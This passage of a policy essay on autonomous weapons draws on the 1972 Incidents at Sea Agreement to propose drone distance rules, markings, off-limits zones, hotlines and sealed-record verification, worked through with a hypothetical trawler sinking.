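- Each side must warn of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead.
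- The navies report collisions and other incidents to each other through their attachés, and meet every year to review them.

A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover civilian ships. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail. The navies sent complaints directly to each other, so an officer could raise a dangerous manoeuvre without starting a public quarrel between governments.

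The agreement probably reduced incidents. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, observed in 1985 that incidents were much less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lynn-Jones (1985), in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, also judged the agreement a success. But the counts came from the navies themselves, and relations were already improving in 1972, when the two governments also signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles. Better evidence is that the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when relations were bad again, and that Lehman still saw an improvement in 1985.

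The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, and in 1984 one collided with the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. It also could not settle disputes over where ships could go. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed.

Similar rules have worked less well between the United States and China, which agreed in 2014 and 2015 on standards for encounters at sea and in the air. In October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over the previous two years. This may be because both navies in 1972 wanted to avoid collisions, whereas China seems to use the risk of collision to discourage American flights. If the neighbour in the trawler case wanted incidents, rules for avoiding them would also achieve little.

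### A version for machines

The 1972 agreement is also out of date for drones, because it defines aircraft as "manned" and warships as having crews. When a Russian fighter hit an American Reaper over the Black Sea in 2023, only the fighter met the agreement's definition of an aircraft.

In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre propose an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also suggest marking autonomous systems, keeping them out of certain areas, and keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control. Measures of this kind need only two willing governments. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for limits and recommend considering confidence-building measures, which are steps short of arms limits that lower the risk of misreading a rival.

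The 1972 agreement left captains to judge how close was too close, but a rule for drones has to specify a minimum distance. An agreement could set a larger distance for faster machines, so that an officer has time to understand an encounter before the two sides meet. If that takes one minute, two boats heading towards each other at 20 metres a second each would close 2.4 kilometres in that time, and two aircraft at 50 metres a second each would close 6 kilometres.

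The governments could also limit how strongly their patrols react to each other. For example, they could agree to each send at most 80 percent as many drones as they see. If each side overestimates the other's number by 10 percent, it will send at most 88 percent as many drones as the other did (0.8 × 1.1), and the number will shrink by about 23 percent or more each time both sides have responded.

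Markings could be a light, a painted symbol or a radio signal that identifies the craft as uncrewed and gives a distance to keep. A naval captain who knows nobody is aboard can risk waiting to see whether an odd turn is just a fault. But a hostile captain can use the same marking to find craft to seize or sink without killing anyone. A state might also mark a crewed boat as uncrewed to test whether its rival would fire, which could get the crew killed and make later markings less believable.

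None of this would have helped the drone identify the trawler as harmless. Fishing boats could carry radio beacons, as many already do, and both states could program their drones never to attack a craft with one. Smugglers and naval crews would then have a reason to carry beacons too. An off-limits area would protect fishing boats better. If neither state had sent armed drones within ten kilometres of the boundary, and the trawler had been inside that strip, the drone would not have been there to make the mistake. But both navies would have to patrol the strip with crews or unarmed machines.

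### Hotlines, and the channel between Washington and Beijing

After the trawler sinks, the drone's owner has perhaps an hour to persuade the neighbour that nobody ordered the attack. With a hotline, the owner can admit the mistake before the neighbour's ships reach the boundary. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call, so the owner should also visibly give up some military advantage, such as by bringing all its armed drones back to port. It could also invite the neighbour to join a search for survivors.

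A hotline between states works only if someone answers it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Governments sometimes refuse calls to show anger, so a channel that requires working-level officers to answer might survive a crisis better than one between ministers.

The United States and China have promised a channel for AI incidents. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Washington announced the channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping. China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

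Trump and Xi met again at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in the week of the Geneva conference. The United States said they had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to РБК-Україна, citing the Guardian. There seems to be no public account of who answers the incident channel, how quickly, or whether anyone has used it. It is also unclear what counts as an AI incident. The term could cover a drone that sinks a boat, or only a cyberattack by software that has escaped its owner's control. The two governments could test the channel every few months with an invented accident. Two other states with a disputed border would need their own channel.

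### What a rival can check

Nuclear inspectors can measure something physical. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by their neutron patterns. Autonomy leaves no such physical trace, and an owner could change the software after an inspection. If the software was trained on examples, reading it may not reveal what it will attack. Researchers are studying how such programs reach their decisions, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

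This is a serious problem for a treaty that requires human control. Supporters can reply that the CCW has no inspectors for its existing protocols either, and that a treaty can still change what most governments buy and what their officers are willing to do. Those changes may be enough to protect civilians from careful states, but they are less reassuring to a navy that might lose its fleet if its rival cheated.

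Voluntary norms have the same verification problem. A state can announce that it tests its drones thoroughly, but its neighbour cannot tell whether it does. Cheating matters less, however, when no state has given up a weapon in return for the promise.

Rules about visible behaviour are much easier to check. A neighbour can see on radar whether a boat came within 2.4 kilometres, and can count the drones that responded to a patrol. It can't tell whether a drone is autonomous, so an off-limits area should exclude all armed uncrewed craft, including those a person steers. The rule would exclude some harmless craft, but both sides could verify compliance with sensors they already have.

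*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to check, after an attack, whether a human controlled the weapon. The armed force would keep a sealed record of each use of a weapon, including the operator's decision, and submit a short code computed from that record. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. Inspectors could ask to open some records without seeing the rest.

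Suppose a force lodges 1,000 codes a year, inspectors open 30 records at random, and opening a record always reveals any violation in that attack. If 50 of the attacks broke the rules, the inspectors have a 79 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only five did, the chance is 14 percent. Random checks would therefore probably expose a force that breaks the rules routinely but miss one that breaks them only in a few important attacks. The code also proves only that nobody changed the record after the code was lodged. A dishonest force could write a false record from the start, or keep no record of an attack it hoped to hide.

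The same method could support the owner's claim that sinking the trawler was a mistake. Before each patrol, the owner would lodge a code for the drone's orders with a neutral state. After the sinking, the owner would release the orders and show that they excluded fishing boats. This would be fairly convincing if the owner had done it for hundreds of uneventful patrols, but less so if the neighbour suspected that the drone had carried a second set of orders. Recovering the drone might be the only way to find out.
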